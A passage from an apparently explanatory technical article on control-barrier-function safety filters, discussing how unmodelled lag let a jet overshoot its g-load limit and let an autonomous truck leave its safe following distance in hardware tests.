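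A simple lag cannot overshoot, so the aircraft must have had dynamics that the model left out. The command passes through a conversion to pitch rate, further control software and the moving surfaces before it affects the load. A system with two stages of lag and feedback can easily overshoot. For example, a second-order response with a damping ratio of 0.7 overshoots a step from 1 to 4 g by about 0.14 g. The designer could clip the command slightly below 4 g or add the missing dynamics to the model.

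The load left its constraint set, although the overshoot was small compared with what the pilot had requested, and the researchers count all 14 tests as successes. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet. For that constraint, Guardrails simulated a backup turn using a model that included the lag, and blended the pilot's command with the backup command as the aircraft approached a limit. An altitude limit also leaves time to correct small errors in the load, whereas a limit on the load itself does not.

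The truck tests by Alan and colleagues in 2022 show a larger gap between simulation and hardware. In simulation, the ordinary filter kept the required distance when the car ahead braked hard from 16 m/s, but on the real truck it failed because of lag. The paper shows the size of that violation only in a graph, but it gives the lowest h for nine settings of the more robust filter. With four of those settings, the truck still left the safe set, by up to 1.27 m.

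*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already shown this problem in simulation. Its filter, designed for a simple truck model, avoided a crash in a high-fidelity simulator, but h became negative. Alan and colleagues later recorded the difference between commanded and actual acceleration on the road and added it to their simple simulation, which then reproduced the failures. A team that logs both signals can do the same for its own machine. Neither the truck tests nor the jet tests isolate actuator saturation, so the hardware evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for lag.
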